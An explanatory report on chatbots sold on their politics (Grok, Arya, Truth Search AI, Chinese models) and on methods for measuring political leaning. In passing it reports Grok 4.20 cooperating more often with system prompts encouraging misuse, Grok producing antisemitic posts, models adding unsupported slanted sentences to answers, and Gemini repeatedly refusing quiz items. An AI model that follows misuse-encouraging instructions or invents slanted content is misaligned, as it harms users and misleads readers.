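# Chatbots sold on their politics, and how far their values differ

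## The products, their promises and what would count as a difference in values

A chatbot such as ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program trained on a vast amount of text to continue and answer what people write. Its answers to questions about subjects such as abortion, taxation and war can lean to one political side. Most chatbot companies promise that their chatbots' answers do not. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, wants its model to be "unbiased and even-handed", and Google and OpenAI make similar claims for Gemini and ChatGPT. A few companies sell a chatbot as politically different from the rest. Chinese chatbots also differ, because state rules govern what they may tell people, but no company advertises this difference.

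A political difference can take at least two forms. A company may change how its model weighs one consideration against another, which affects its answers on many kinds of subjects. Or it may block or rewrite answers only on a list of subjects. A user who asks only about the listed subjects cannot tell which the company has done.

### What the makers promise

Grok is made by xAI, which Elon Musk launched in July 2023 and which now trades as SpaceXAI. Musk had announced the idea on Fox News that April. He complained that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to be politically correct and promised a "maximum truth-seeking AI" instead, according to Built In's *Everything You Need to Know About xAI, the Company Behind Grok*. xAI's *Our Mission* gives the company's purpose as understanding the universe and does not mention politics.

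The openly political pitch came in late February 2026, when Musk posted that "Grok 4.20 is BASED", internet slang for holding one's opinions without apology. He added screenshots in which Grok answered "No" when asked whether America is on stolen land, while ChatGPT and Claude answered yes and Gemini called the matter complex. *Musk, xAI tout newest Grok update as only 'non-woke' platform* (Miller, 2026) quotes an xAI spokesperson calling the model "the only non-woke AI in existence" ("woke" being the American right's word for left-wing attitudes on race, sex and history). About five weeks later, xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) described the same model as a "helpful, truth-seeking AI assistant" and reported no test of its political leaning. By July 2026 the company was pitching Grok 4.5 mainly at programmers, though Musk still called it "maximally truth-seeking", according to Axios'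 *Scoop* (2026).

"Truth-seeking" and "non-woke" are separate promises, and a model could keep either while breaking the other. A tester can check the first against facts, whereas the second only places Grok to the right of its rivals. Musk's screenshots bear on the second at most, since whether a country stands on stolen land depends on what one counts as theft and as rightful ownership. The company has published one figure that bears on neutrality, a "bias rate" of 20.4% in SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026), which it obtained by comparing the model's answers to opposing framings of the same contentious question. It does not state which side the answers favoured or how rival models fared, and the section on behaviour in SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card*, from August 2026, has no such figure. A claim of neutrality can now win or lose a company government business, because in July 2025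 President Trump signed an order against "woke AI" that seeks to limit federal purchases to "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral models, according to Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*

Gab, a right-wing social network, makes a much plainer claim for its chatbot Arya. The company describes it as "built with Christian values and conservative principles" (quoted in Schaul (2026), *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*). Gab's founder and chief executive, Andrew Torba, invites the audience of his *Parallel Polis Podcast* to imagine an AI that "reflects your Christian values". After Grok produced a run of antisemitic posts in 2025, he emailed Gab's users that Arya was the only model "to consistently test on the right-wing quadrant of the political compass", a popular quiz that places people on an economic and a social axis. He also called the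 lack of censorship that Grok had briefly shown a "foundational feature" of Arya. The email appears in *Gab AI*, by FCAS, a campaign group against antisemitism, which also points out that Gab has published nothing about how it trained or instructed the model. Among these claims, only Torba's is explicitly about values, and it is specific enough to check.

Truth Search AI belongs to Truth Social, President Trump's social network. Its owner, Trump Media (2025), opened the tool for public testing on 6 August 2025, with the search company Perplexity supplying the engine. The announcement doesn't promise conservative answers, but the chief executive, Devin Nunes, spoke of the "Patriot Economy", and the company describes its mission as ending "Big Tech's assault on free speech". Trump Media promised to "exponentially increase the amount of information available to its users", and a Perplexity executive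 promised "direct, reliable answers with transparent citations". But on the day of the launch, Axios' *Truth Social's Perplexity search comes with Trump-friendly media sources* (2025) included a warning that users might get results from only a narrow set of outlets, most of them supporters of Trump.

The best-known Chinese models are DeepSeek (from the company of the same name), Qwen (from the retail and cloud group Alibaba) and Kimi (from the start-up Moonshot AI). Their makers compete on ability and price, so there is no political marketing claim to test. The models differ politically because their makers are legally required to restrict answers on regulated topics, such as Tiananmen or Taiwan. It is unclear how far the effect of this restriction extends, but it may not extend far. On American policy disputes, Schaul found that DeepSeek's model leaned left almost as much as OpenAI's.

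### How a company builds an assistant

The company first builds a base model by feeding a program a very large body of text and adjusting it repeatedly until it predicts well what comes next. For Grok 4.5, SpaceXAI lists as training data publicly available data, data it generated itself and data it had secured the rights to. The base model can continue any text but does not yet behave like an assistant. It already has a slant from its training data. Ceren Budak, who studies technology and polarization at the University of Michigan, told Schaul that such data tends to reflect the values of Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic people.

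Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. The company first trains it to imitate example answers. Then the model writes its own answers, people or other models score them, and further training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. xAI says it taught Grok 4.20 when to refuse requests by training it on examples that reason through the company's refusal policy, then rewarding it for telling harmful requests from harmless ones. It also says it discouraged lying, flattery and other bad habits by having a second language model judge how serious each lapse was and lowering the reward accordingly.

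xAI used these methods against crime, weapons and deceit. Nothing in them depends on the subject, however. A company that told the judging model to mark down "politically correct" answers, or unpatriotic ones, would get a political assistant out of the same machinery. It would also matter how the company wrote that instruction. A judge with a list of forbidden topics trains a restriction on those topics. A judge with a general view of what counts most in life trains something closer to values. Both end up in the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model.

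The remaining layers are outside the weights. The system prompt consists of written instructions that the company places before every conversation, usually hidden from the user, and can rewrite within minutes. SpaceXAI reports that its system prompts steer Grok 4.5 toward "honesty and maximal truth-seeking", so by its own account at least part of the advertised quality comes from these instructions. When users complained in July 2025 that Grok had moved to the right, Lucas Hansen of the nonprofit CivAI told Fortune (2025) that a change to the system prompt was the cause.

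Many assistants also search the web and write their answer from what they find. Whoever chooses the sites that the search covers influences the answer, even if the model itself has no political leaning. Finally, a service filter is software that reads the question or the answer and blocks or replaces it. SpaceXAI describes "input and topical filters" against weapons-making, self-harm and the sexual abuse of children, and the same engineering could be used to filter out Tiananmen.

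A political difference can enter at any of these points, and a single product may carry several at once.

### Four tests

Suppose a town wants to build a clinic on the site of an old cemetery, and some families object. Should the council go ahead?

Suppose an ordinary model weighs the patients' needs against the families' grief and narrowly favours the clinic. Adding a service filter with Tibet on its list of topics doesn't change the answer, because cemeteries aren't on the list. If the town were in Tibet, the filter would replace the answer with a refusal or an approved formula. With the filter off, the model would answer the Tibetan version like any other. A model trained to give more weight to ancestral custom would side with the families wherever the town was, and turning off a filter wouldn't remove that preference, because it comes from the training.

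A value difference is a difference in how a model weighs considerations. It must remain when the outer layers are removed (the removal test) and show on questions nobody targeted (the breadth test). Topic-level filtering fails the breadth test because it changes answers only on the targeted subjects. A consistency test helps rule out noise, and a separability test shows how firmly the difference is embedded in the model's weights.

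Removal means stripping the layers one at a time and asking again. How far an outsider gets depends on what the company has published.

| Layer | How a tester takes it away | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Service filter | Run the published weights on another computer | Many companies keep their weights private |
| Sources | Turn off search, or supply other documents | Some products offer no such choice |
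| System prompt | Query the model through the API, the programmers' access route, with other instructions | The company may add a text of its own |
| Post-training | Retrain or edit the weights, or question the base model | Both need published weights, and a base model does not answer like an assistant |
| Text beneath the base model | Impossible; compare models that learned from other text | Companies rarely disclose that text in full |

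Chinese companies have published the weights of many of their models, which makes them easier to examine than the American products. xAI published the weights of Grok-1 in March 2024, but Musk's boasts of 2026 concern much later models. xAI's API does not give access to a bare model either. According to the *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), xAI puts a fixed text about its safety policy before every API conversation and filters the input. A Grok answer obtained through the API has fewer layers around it than one from the consumer app, but it still does not reflect the weights alone.

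If a chatbot keeps a behaviour after its filters and instructions are removed, that does not prove much by itself. A company can train a refusal about Tiananmen into the model's weights, where it will outlast any filter or instruction but still concern only Tiananmen. Conversely, an instruction to prize tradition above equality could affect answers on many subjects and stop doing so as soon as someone deletes it.

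This is why breadth needs its own test, on questions the maker had no reason to prepare for. The examples in Grok's advertising are poorly suited to this. Musk and other users picked the questions about stolen land and whether Trump is a racist because Grok's answers stood out, and a company that adjusted its model at all would have adjusted it on those subjects. A question about a quarrel over a cemetery would be more informative. Testers of Chinese models can use the rules to see which subjects are sensitive and choose others, but testers of Arya have to guess. The results may also be mixed. In New York Times tests summarized by FlowingData (2025), updates to Grok moved more than half of its answers to the right and about a third to the left.

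The consistency test repeats a question in different words, in another language, or as an open question instead of a quiz item. If a model agrees with a statement and then disagrees when asked again, its first answer is poor evidence of any value. Brookings asked everything three times for this reason (Arya's answers varied on 42.5% of the questions), and Schaul had a program repeat each question five times. Inconsistent answers are stronger evidence against a value than consistent answers are for one, because a filter that returns the same refusal every time is also consistent.

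Separability is whether a restriction can be removed from a model's weights without changing its other answers. Suppose researchers retrain a model until it talks freely about Tiananmen. The restriction was separable if the model's answers about tax, marriage and arithmetic stay the same, and entangled with the rest of the model if they change. Side effects of this kind are common in training. xAI found that Grok 4.20 followed system prompts better than its predecessors and, as a result, also cooperated more often with system prompts that encouraged misuse, at a rate of 0.32 against 0.20 for Grok 4.1. The test is hard to interpret because retraining is imprecise, and a change in other answers may result from clumsy retraining rather than from how the original maker built the restriction.

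### Whether the layer matters to anyone but engineers

If the aim is to know what a chatbot is telling the public this month, the test should cover the product as sold, with every layer in place, rather than each layer separately. Someone who asks Truth Search AI about tariffs reads only its answer, and whether the slant comes from the weights or from a list of approved websites makes no difference to what she then believes. Such answers can be widely read. Gab's chatbot began to answer users on Musk's network X in July 2025, and FCAS counted more than 56,000 replies from it within a few weeks, and over nine million views of its posts.

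A test covers only the questions someone thought to ask, so it is a poor guide to how a chatbot will answer the new ones that politics keeps producing. When the United States and Israel attacked Iran in early 2026, users immediately asked chatbots whether Trump had been right to authorize the strike. Miller reports that Grok answered yes and ChatGPT answered no. A filter on a list of topics doesn't affect answers about a new event until somebody adds it to the list, unless an existing entry happens to cover it, whereas a model that weighs things differently will answer differently from the start. Predicting answers to new questions therefore requires knowing which of the two explains a chatbot's answers.

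The layer also determines how easily an owner can change the product. In July 2025 Grok named misinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilization. Musk called the response idiotic and promised a fix by morning, and the next day Grok named low birth rates. Brookings says further training most likely explains Grok's changes, but a rewritten instruction would explain an overnight change at least as well. In either case, an owner who can install a stance overnight can remove it as quickly, so a customer who chose the product for that stance has little assurance that it will last. Changing the weights takes more work than rewriting an instruction and risks side effects, and the text a base model was trained on stays the same until the company trains a new one.

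The same model can reach users as several different products, so anyone who objects that only the whole product's behaviour counts has to decide which product they mean. SpaceXAI released Grok 4.5 through its API, coding tools, office software and resellers, and planned to add it to the consumer apps later. A business that calls the model with its own instructions does not get the same product as a user of X, and someone who downloads a Chinese model's weights runs it without the filter on the maker's own service. Arya shows how large the difference may be. Brookings gave quizzes to the paid chatbot and got conservative answers to almost every question, while Schaul asked for short written answers through the API and got left-leaning arguments twelve times as often as right-leaning ones. The two studies also differed in date and format, so the missing outer layers are only one possible explanation.

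## How a chatbot's political leaning is measured

Testers measure a chatbot's political leaning in four main ways. They can give it a quiz with fixed answers, as Brookings did with Arya, or have it write short answers, as Schaul did for the Washington Post. They can also ask it for left-wing and right-wing versions of the same piece of work and compare them, or show its answers to members of the public and ask which way the answers lean. The four methods often give different results for the same chatbot because they measure different things.

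### Quizzes with fixed answers

The Political Compass is an online quiz of 62 statements, such as the claim that it is foolish to be proud of one's country of birth. Respondents choose one of four answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. The quiz gives them a score on an economic axis, from left to right, and a social axis, from libertarian to authoritarian. The economic score depends on only 18 of the statements, according to *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). Pew Research's typology quiz has 16 questions, and its results range from "progressive left" to "faith and flag conservative".

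In autumn 2025 Brookings gave both quizzes to seven chatbots: ChatGPT, Claude, Llama, Gemini, Grok, Arya and Truth Search. Using wording from a 2024 study by David Rozado, the testers asked each chatbot for a sense of its preferences and told it to choose the most appropriate of the listed answers. They opened a new chat window for each question, asked it three times, and entered the most frequent answer into the quiz, or the median if all three differed. When a chatbot declined, they told it to pick one of the options, up to five times. Nearly all of them answered after being told once or twice, but Gemini kept refusing, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 often either refused or picked an option while stating that the choice was arbitrary. Because Brookings used the consumer products, its results reflect each model together with its system prompt and any web search.

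The nudging is a weak point because an answer given only after repeated demands shows what a chatbot picks when nothing else is allowed, and few users ask questions that way. A refusal can't be placed on the compass, so *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (Wachter, Radloff and colleagues, 2025) treats declining to answer separately from leaning. xAI's published instructions for Grok allow it to ignore a forced format when the question is political and subjective. Taking the median also hides how much the answers vary, as Brookings acknowledges.

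The best-known critique is *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), by Röttger and colleagues, who found that ten of the twelve earlier studies they reviewed had used prompts meant to make the model pick one of the four answers. In their own tests, as summarized in *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025), models gave different answers when they could write freely, and small changes in wording altered those answers too. If a model agrees with a statement in the quiz but argues against it in a paragraph, the quiz has mostly measured the effect of its own format.

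Other critics object to the questions. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) calls the Political Compass poorly documented and reports that it exaggerates the bias of some popular models, including a version of GPT-3.5. It recommends using questions from the World Values Survey, which survey researchers designed and validated, and allowing open-ended answers. The quiz's official translations may also not be equivalent, so a model may score further left in Spanish than in English only because the questions differ. It is also unclear what else a quiz score predicts. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, 2026) found no significant relation between a model's quiz position and its errors in classifying political bias in texts.

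Defenders of these tests reply that the direction of the results is stable even if the exact position isn't. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) relies on Rozado's finding that models lean the same way across many questionnaires, and Brookings says the quizzes "provide some signal" about a model's values. A test built for Danish elections gave similar results, placing all the models that Stephanie Brandl and her colleagues tried at or to the left of the centre, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026).

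I think the reply is right as far as it goes.

The results don't scatter to both sides, as they would if the fixed format only added noise. But the questionnaires mostly share that format, so their agreement cannot show that the same leaning appears in ordinary answers. Even the direction of the leaning sometimes differs between questionnaires. In Brookings' own test, Grok shifted right on one quiz and came out on the left in the other.

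### Short answers scored by a reporter

For the Washington Post's June 2026 test, Schaul took questions from a study of public perceptions by the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall. He sent them to six models through the API, five times each, with the Post's own system prompt, which limited answers to 30 words at a ninth-grade reading level and ruled out the first person and titles. A reporter then marked whether each response contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both. Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias* gives the shares of responses with each leaning, and The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* lists the model versions.

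| Model | Only left-leaning | Only right-leaning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 80% | 3% | 17% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% | 7% | 23% |
| Arya (Gab) | 50% | 3% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 43% | 0% | 57% |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 40% | 33% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 7% | 0% | 93% |

GPT-5.5 backed higher taxes on the wealthy and a single-payer health system, and both it and DeepSeek's model argued against the death penalty. Grok took only the right-leaning side on trans rights, which is also Musk's position. Gemini was the only model to offer an argument for using the military to conquer new territory. (The shares for Arya imply a ratio of about fifteen to one, not the twelve to one that the Post stated.)

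Mediaite calls Grok and Gemini by far the most balanced, but in different ways. Gemini usually put both sides into the same answer. Grok did so in only 27% of cases, less often than Claude or Arya. It looks balanced overall because its one-sided answers were split between the two sides. A user who asks Grok a single question will probably get only one side of the argument.

Google told the Post that it designs Gemini to give balanced responses that favour no ideology. Anthropic said that it trains Claude to treat different political viewpoints equally and tests for bias before every launch. OpenAI, SpaceX, DeepSeek and Gab did not respond.

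The Post published its code, and a critic reran the test on two of the models for *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. After reproducing results close to the Post's, the critic removed the word limit, then the whole system prompt, and finally the questions on which one answer had little support in either party. The critic kept a question only if at least 30% of Democrats supported the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans supported the right-leaning one. The table shows the share of answers that contained only a left-leaning argument.

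| Condition | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's own result | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| Rerun without the word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| Rerun without the system prompt | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| Also without the fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

None of the instructions mentioned politics. A 30-word answer has little room for a second side. The ban on titles also seemed to have an effect, though it was within the margin of error, possibly because the instruction called the answer an "essay", and writers usually argue one case in an essay.

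The critic's figures cast more doubt on the size of the Post's result than on its direction. When two newer language models rescored the answers for any preference between the sides, 72.6% of GPT-5.5's answers still favoured the left at least slightly, compared with 29.5% of Claude's. Checking only whether an answer mentions both sides misses this leaning. As one reader commented under the essay, a model could mention both sides every time and still pick the left-wing policy whenever someone made it choose.

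Some of the scoring is also open to dispute. A model that reports the economic evidence on tariffs will usually sound sceptical of them, and the Post's method counts that as left-leaning. The Decoder similarly objects that some right-leaning positions in the test conflict with scientific consensus. A tester who accepts this objection would first have to decide which questions have a factual answer, and people disagree about that along party lines too.

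### The same request from both sides

Paired prompts avoid the need to label an answer left or right. The tester asks, for example, for one persuasive essay supporting Democratic health policy and another supporting Republican health policy, then checks whether the two are equally thorough. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes an automated version in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers to 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, including requests for essays, stories, jokes and analysis. A pair counts as even-handed if both answers are helpful and similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence, so three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score badly.

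Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% on this measure, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Anthropic treats the top four as about equal. It also found that Opus 4.1 acknowledged the opposing view in 46% of its answers and Grok 4 in 34%. Refusals ranged from almost never for Grok 4 to 9% for Llama 4. Anthropic tested Claude, Grok and Llama with their makers' system prompts but GPT-5 and Gemini without one, and it says such prompts can noticeably affect the result. It has since reported the same kinds of measures for Claude Opus 4.5. SpaceXAI's "bias rate" for Grok 4.5 uses a different scale, so it can't be compared with these scores.

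A high score means that a model serves both camps equally well. It doesn't measure how the model answers a plain question from someone in neither camp. A model may also lose points for accurately reporting that the evidence is strong for one side and weak for the other.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes an evaluation built around the tone of the question. It uses about 500 prompts, five for each of 100 topics, ranging from angrily liberal through neutral to angrily conservative. One prompt about the border asks what role it plays in security and the economy, while another declares that the country is being invaded. GPT-5 thinking, one of OpenAI's own models, graded ChatGPT's answers from 0 to 1, with lower scores better, for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as its own, covering only one side, and refusing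 without good reason.

Two older models, o3 and GPT-4o, had worst-case bias scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and OpenAI says the GPT-5 models cut bias by about 30%. Neutral questions produced little bias. Emotionally charged questions produced more, and liberal ones had a larger effect than conservative ones. OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias, but that total includes responses unrelated to politics. The evaluation leaves out web search, so it would miss any slant in the choice of sources.

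Both companies used their own models as graders. Anthropic checked its results with other graders and found that Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92% of individual judgments of even-handedness, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed on 85%. But agreement between models doesn't rule out a shared bias. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* also reports that the models disagreed about what even-handedness requires, which most affected the grading of Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of answers in which one merely observed that the issue was complex, while Claude failed it.

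*How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) partly addresses judges' bias by using three judges from different developers and reporting only how far a model's answers move from a baseline. This assumes that each judge's bias stays roughly constant. The method can measure how an instruction or a user's stated opinion shifts a model's answers, but not the model's original political leaning.

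### Ratings by the public

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and asked 10,007 Americans to judge the political leaning of the answers without seeing the models' names. According to the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), the participants compared answers in pairs and made 180,126 evaluations. A model's score is the average of these judgments.

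*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that people saw nearly all the models' answers to 18 of the 30 questions as left-leaning. Republicans perceived a slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats in those of seven. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, four times that of Google's, and xAI's had the second strongest. Google's and DeepSeek's models were on average statistically indistinguishable from neutral. Hall's essay *AI’s Political Architecture* reports that xAI's Grok ranked as the most left-leaning in a later round, which covered the major models released by late summer 2025.

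One question was whether to abolish the death penalty. An Alibaba model's answer was that abolition promotes fairness and shows that life is always valuable, with no mention of victims' families or deterrence. Raters placed this answer on the left, one from Gemini at neutral, and one from Amazon's Nova fairly far to the right. The researchers also found that a short instruction to be neutral made the answers seem less slanted, so the results of this test, like those of the Post's, can change with the system prompt.

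Hall argues that companies should not grade themselves, and that language models' ratings of political bias often differ from the public's. He acknowledges that his own method, a survey of 10,000 people, also has limits. People may see a correct answer as slanted or a false one as neutral. The result depends on who does the rating, so an answer that Americans place on the left might look moderate in Denmark. The survey is also too expensive to repeat for every new model.

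### Role-play under pressure

Chatbots often answer direct political questions cautiously. *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) tries to get around this by putting eight models through 20 role-played conflicts on subjects such as a living wage, surveillance cameras and a halfway house in the neighbourhood. Each conflict has four stages, in which the model reacts to the situation, weighs competing loyalties, states what is non-negotiable as a deadline approaches, and says what it sacrificed. Afterwards, it comments on its own conduct out of character.

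Three language models rated every response on ten traits from 0 to 20. Five traits count as left-leaning, among them egalitarianism and openness to difference, and five as right-leaning, among them respect for tradition and individual responsibility. For each trait *t* with rating *r*, the benchmark subtracts 10 and multiplies by a weight *w*, positive for left-leaning traits and negative for right-leaning ones:

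overall score = Σ *w*ₜ(*r*ₜ − 10)

The weights sum to zero, and the score runs from −100 (right) to +100 (left). Seven of the eight models scored on the left: Llama at 38.6, DeepSeek at 37.3, GPT-5.4-mini at 29.1, Gemini at 28.4, two versions of Qwen at about 26 and Claude at 24.8. Grok 4.1 averaged −7.8, but its results varied so much between scenarios that the difference from zero was not statistically significant. The paper also reports scores of −22.7 and −17.8 for Grok, so the model's exact position is uncertain.

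The models took firmer positions in the staged conflicts. On a commitment scale from 0 to 5, they averaged 3.08 when asked directly and 4.47 during the role-play. They seldom changed sides as the pressure grew, and none moved more than 8.5 points between the first stage and the last. However, rewording a scenario made more difference in the later stages.

When Khetan and Khetan gave the judges a deliberately balanced response, it scored +15.5, which is left of centre on the scale. Measured from that score, Claude is about nine points to the left and Grok about 23 to the right. The choice of traits may explain why the balanced response scored as it did. "Nuanced pragmatism" counts as left-leaning and "moral certainty" as right-leaning, so a model moves left by weighing both sides carefully and right by sounding sure of itself. In the version of the results that puts Grok at −17.8, moral certainty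 alone contributes −7.9. Grok differs from the other models in more than tone, though, since it scored 7.5 on egalitarianism and they all scored above 14.

Role-play also makes it hard to separate the model from the character. In the surveillance scenario, Grok played a privacy absolutist who planned an open letter and a class action. Out of character afterwards, it wrote that it had underplayed compromise solutions. Khetan and Khetan accept that they cannot fully separate the two.

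### Why one chatbot gets several verdicts

The same model can get different results from different tests, and all of them can be accurate. For example, a model might slightly favour a higher minimum wage. On a quiz that makes it pick a side, it picks "agree" every time, so it is placed on the left. In an ordinary conversation, it explains both positions, and readers find it fair. On paired prompts, which ask for speeches for and against, it writes two equally good speeches and gets a perfect score. When limited to 30 words, it gives only the argument it finds stronger.

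Grok 4 scored 96% for even-handedness in Anthropic's test. *Evaluating political bias in LLMs*, by Promptfoo, a company that sells testing software, used an agreement scale and placed the same version left of centre, though closer to neutral than most other models. These findings are compatible, since a model can help both sides equally and still agree more often with one of them.

Most other comparisons differ in both the test used and the model version tested. The public rated DeepSeek's models of early 2025 as neutral on average, and a year later the Post found its V4 Pro one-sidedly left-leaning in 70% of cases. The model's politics may have changed, or the 30-word limit may have removed qualifications that made earlier answers seem fair. The type of question also matters. News Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports that when the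 firm Forum AI put more than 3,100 news questions to four chatbots in May 2026, Grok's biased answers mostly favoured the right, while those of the other three favoured the left.

A model that is far left on half the questions and far right on the other half gets the same average score as one that is moderate throughout. The answers to individual questions are therefore more useful than the average for distinguishing a difference in values from topic-level filtering.

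The choice of subjects limits all of these tests in the same way. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall chose 30 of the most prominent issues in American politics, and Anthropic's and OpenAI's topics are also mostly American controversies, so these subjects are poorly suited to the breadth test. Some of the role-played conflicts suit it better. GPT supported building the halfway house, while Claude and Grok opposed it, although Claude's overall score was well to the left of Grok's.

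## Truth Search AI and the effect of limiting sources

In Brookings' tests, Truth Search AI cited almost only conservative outlets but still scored on the left in both quizzes. Trump Media probably limited which websites the product searches without changing the language model, which would explain the result.

### How an answer engine works

Perplexity, which supplies Truth Search AI, calls its product an "answer engine", which combines a search engine with a language model. The software turns a user's question into search queries, fetches matching pages, picks out the passages closest in meaning to the question, and ranks them by relevance, date and site credibility (Triedman and Shmatikov, *MillStone*, 2025). The language model receives the best passages together with the question and writes an answer with links. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation.

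The model writes using both the passages and what it learned in training, which included a great deal about tariffs, elections and presidents.

Perplexity sells this service to other companies through an API, and choosing the sources was one of the features customers requested most, according to Axios. The documentation of TanStack, which makes programming tools that connect to Perplexity's search, says a customer can list up to 20 entries, either as the only sites to search or as sites to leave out, but not both. An entry can be a whole site, a section of one, or an ending such as ".gov". The search tool works with models from OpenAI or Anthropic, and a programmer can switch between them by changing a few words of code.

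Leaving out 20 sites hardly affects a search of the web, while searching only 20 sites removes nearly all of it.

### What Truth Search AI cites

On launch day, Axios put seven questions to Truth Search AI and to the free public version of Perplexity at about the same time. Six were about politics, such as why Trump was impeached and whether he lost the 2020 election, and the seventh was whether the new *Naked Gun* film was any good. Fox News was either the most common source or the only source for every Truth Search AI answer. Its other sources were Fox Business, the Washington Times and the Epoch Times. Public Perplexity cited Wikipedia, Reddit, YouTube, NPR, Esquire and Politico, among others. The two products had no sources in common, but most of their answers were similar.

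This is close to a removal test, because the supplier and the questions were the same but the sources differed. But there were only seven questions, and most have a settled factual answer. Truth Social may also have added its own instructions.

Other testers saw the same sources. *Truth Social's new AI search engine basically just pushes Fox News* describes a test in which every link went to a conservative publication, and most went to Fox. A reporter quoted in Genetic Literacy Project's *Truth Social rolled out an AI Chatbot* (2025) asked Truth Search AI how to cope with media bias. The answer recommended reading outlets from both left and right, but it cited four Fox News articles and a 400-page report from the federal health department on the treatment of children.

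Many of the sources had little to do with the question. Brookings asked whether public money should support independent broadcasters when the Trump administration was trying to cut funds for PBS and NPR. Truth Search cited one article on public broadcasting, two on education, and one each on Trump at the United Nations, the House committee on the January 6 riot, and the Chinese Communist Party.

Trump Media hasn't confirmed that it limits the sources. Its launch announcement mentioned no restriction, and the company did not reply to Axios. Perplexity told Axios that any such limit would be Truth Social's choice. Its spokesman, Jesse Dwyer, first told the Washington Post that Truth Social had used the source-selection feature. He later said only that it probably had, because Perplexity cannot see its customers' settings (Harwell, 2025, *New chatbot on Trump’s Truth Social platform keeps contradicting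 him*). The chatbot's citations support his first statement. Blocking 20 sites would not have kept Wikipedia, Reddit and every mainstream newspaper out of so many answers, so Truth Social most likely supplied a short list of permitted sites. The health department's report suggests that the list also includes some government sites.

### What Truth Search AI answers

Within days of the launch, reporters found the tool contradicting the president. When Harwell asked it about several of Trump's claims, it answered that tariffs are a tax on Americans, that the 2020 election was not stolen, and that the Trump family's cryptocurrency investments are a potential conflict of interest. He also asked whether tariffs were lifting the stock market, as Trump had just posted, and it attributed the gains to other causes, such as higher corporate earnings. The Daily Beast's *Even Trump’s Own Chatbot Is Too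 Woke for Him* adds that it rejected the claim that inflation under Joe Biden was the highest in American history. Trump said at a news conference that crime in Washington was out of control, but the tool said crime had been falling.

The tool still behaved this way in November 2025, when The Bulwark, a political news site, asked it five questions. One was whether Trump had lied in calling the 2020 election rigged and stolen. The answer, quoted in Mediaite's *Truth Social’s New AI Tool Hammers Trump Over Tariffs*, was yes, on the grounds that courts, investigators and Trump's own advisers had found no evidence for the claim.

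These tests don't show that the tool leans left, because the reporters mostly chose subjects on which Trump's claims conflict with the public record, and a careful conservative would give many of the same answers. The tool's output also matched Trump's view that AI is among the most important technological revolutions in history.

The quizzes are better evidence of a leaning because most of their questions have no factual answer. Brookings found Truth Search left of centre on both the economic and social axes of the Political Compass. On Pew's quiz it was an "outsider left", Pew's name for a group of liberals who are also unhappy with the Democratic Party. Truth Search answered two of the Political Compass statements only once and otherwise refused, so Brookings had to rely on a single response for each. More importantly, Brookings did not test Perplexity without the restriction, so it could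 not tell whether the conservative sources had moved the result somewhat to the right.

Little about the product seems to have changed in 2026. In May, CJR's *Going Nuclear* (2026) still described the search tool as powered by Perplexity, and its reporter found that the tool kept crashing. Devin Nunes, the chief executive who launched it, had left in late April, and Trump Media was considering spinning off Truth Social as a separate company. Truth Social's audience is small, with 22.5 million visits in March against 4.4 billion for X. In October a YouTuber asked seven AI models to estimate Trump's IQ from interview transcripts, and Truth Social's was among those that gave an unflattering answer, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump's Very Own Truth Social AI Evaluates His Interview Transcripts* (2026). The result suggests that the owner had still not trained or instructed the tool to flatter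 him, though it is worthless as a measure of anyone's intelligence.

### Why the citations changed more than the answers

If the retrieved pages don't address the question, the model has to answer from what it learned in training. An article about the Chinese Communist Party, for example, contains no argument about funding public broadcasters. Brookings saw little sign that anyone had retrained the model to be more conservative.

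Wang, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Hallucinations*, measured which way models lean when they fill such gaps. They gave four models 21,727 American political news articles, one at a time, asked a neutral question about each, and told them to answer only from the article. Depending on the model, 7.8% to 21.3% of the sentences in the answers had no support in the article or contradicted it. A second program classified those sentences as left-leaning or right-leaning where it could. When the article came from a right-leaning outlet, 63.2% of the classified sentences were left-leaning, slightly below the 67.5% for left-leaning and right-leaning articles together.

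The exact percentages call for some caution because the classifier had to label even bland sentences left or right, and it was far from perfect on whole articles, which are easier to judge. The four models were also small or old. But the result fits Truth Search well, since its sources often left gaps for the model to fill.

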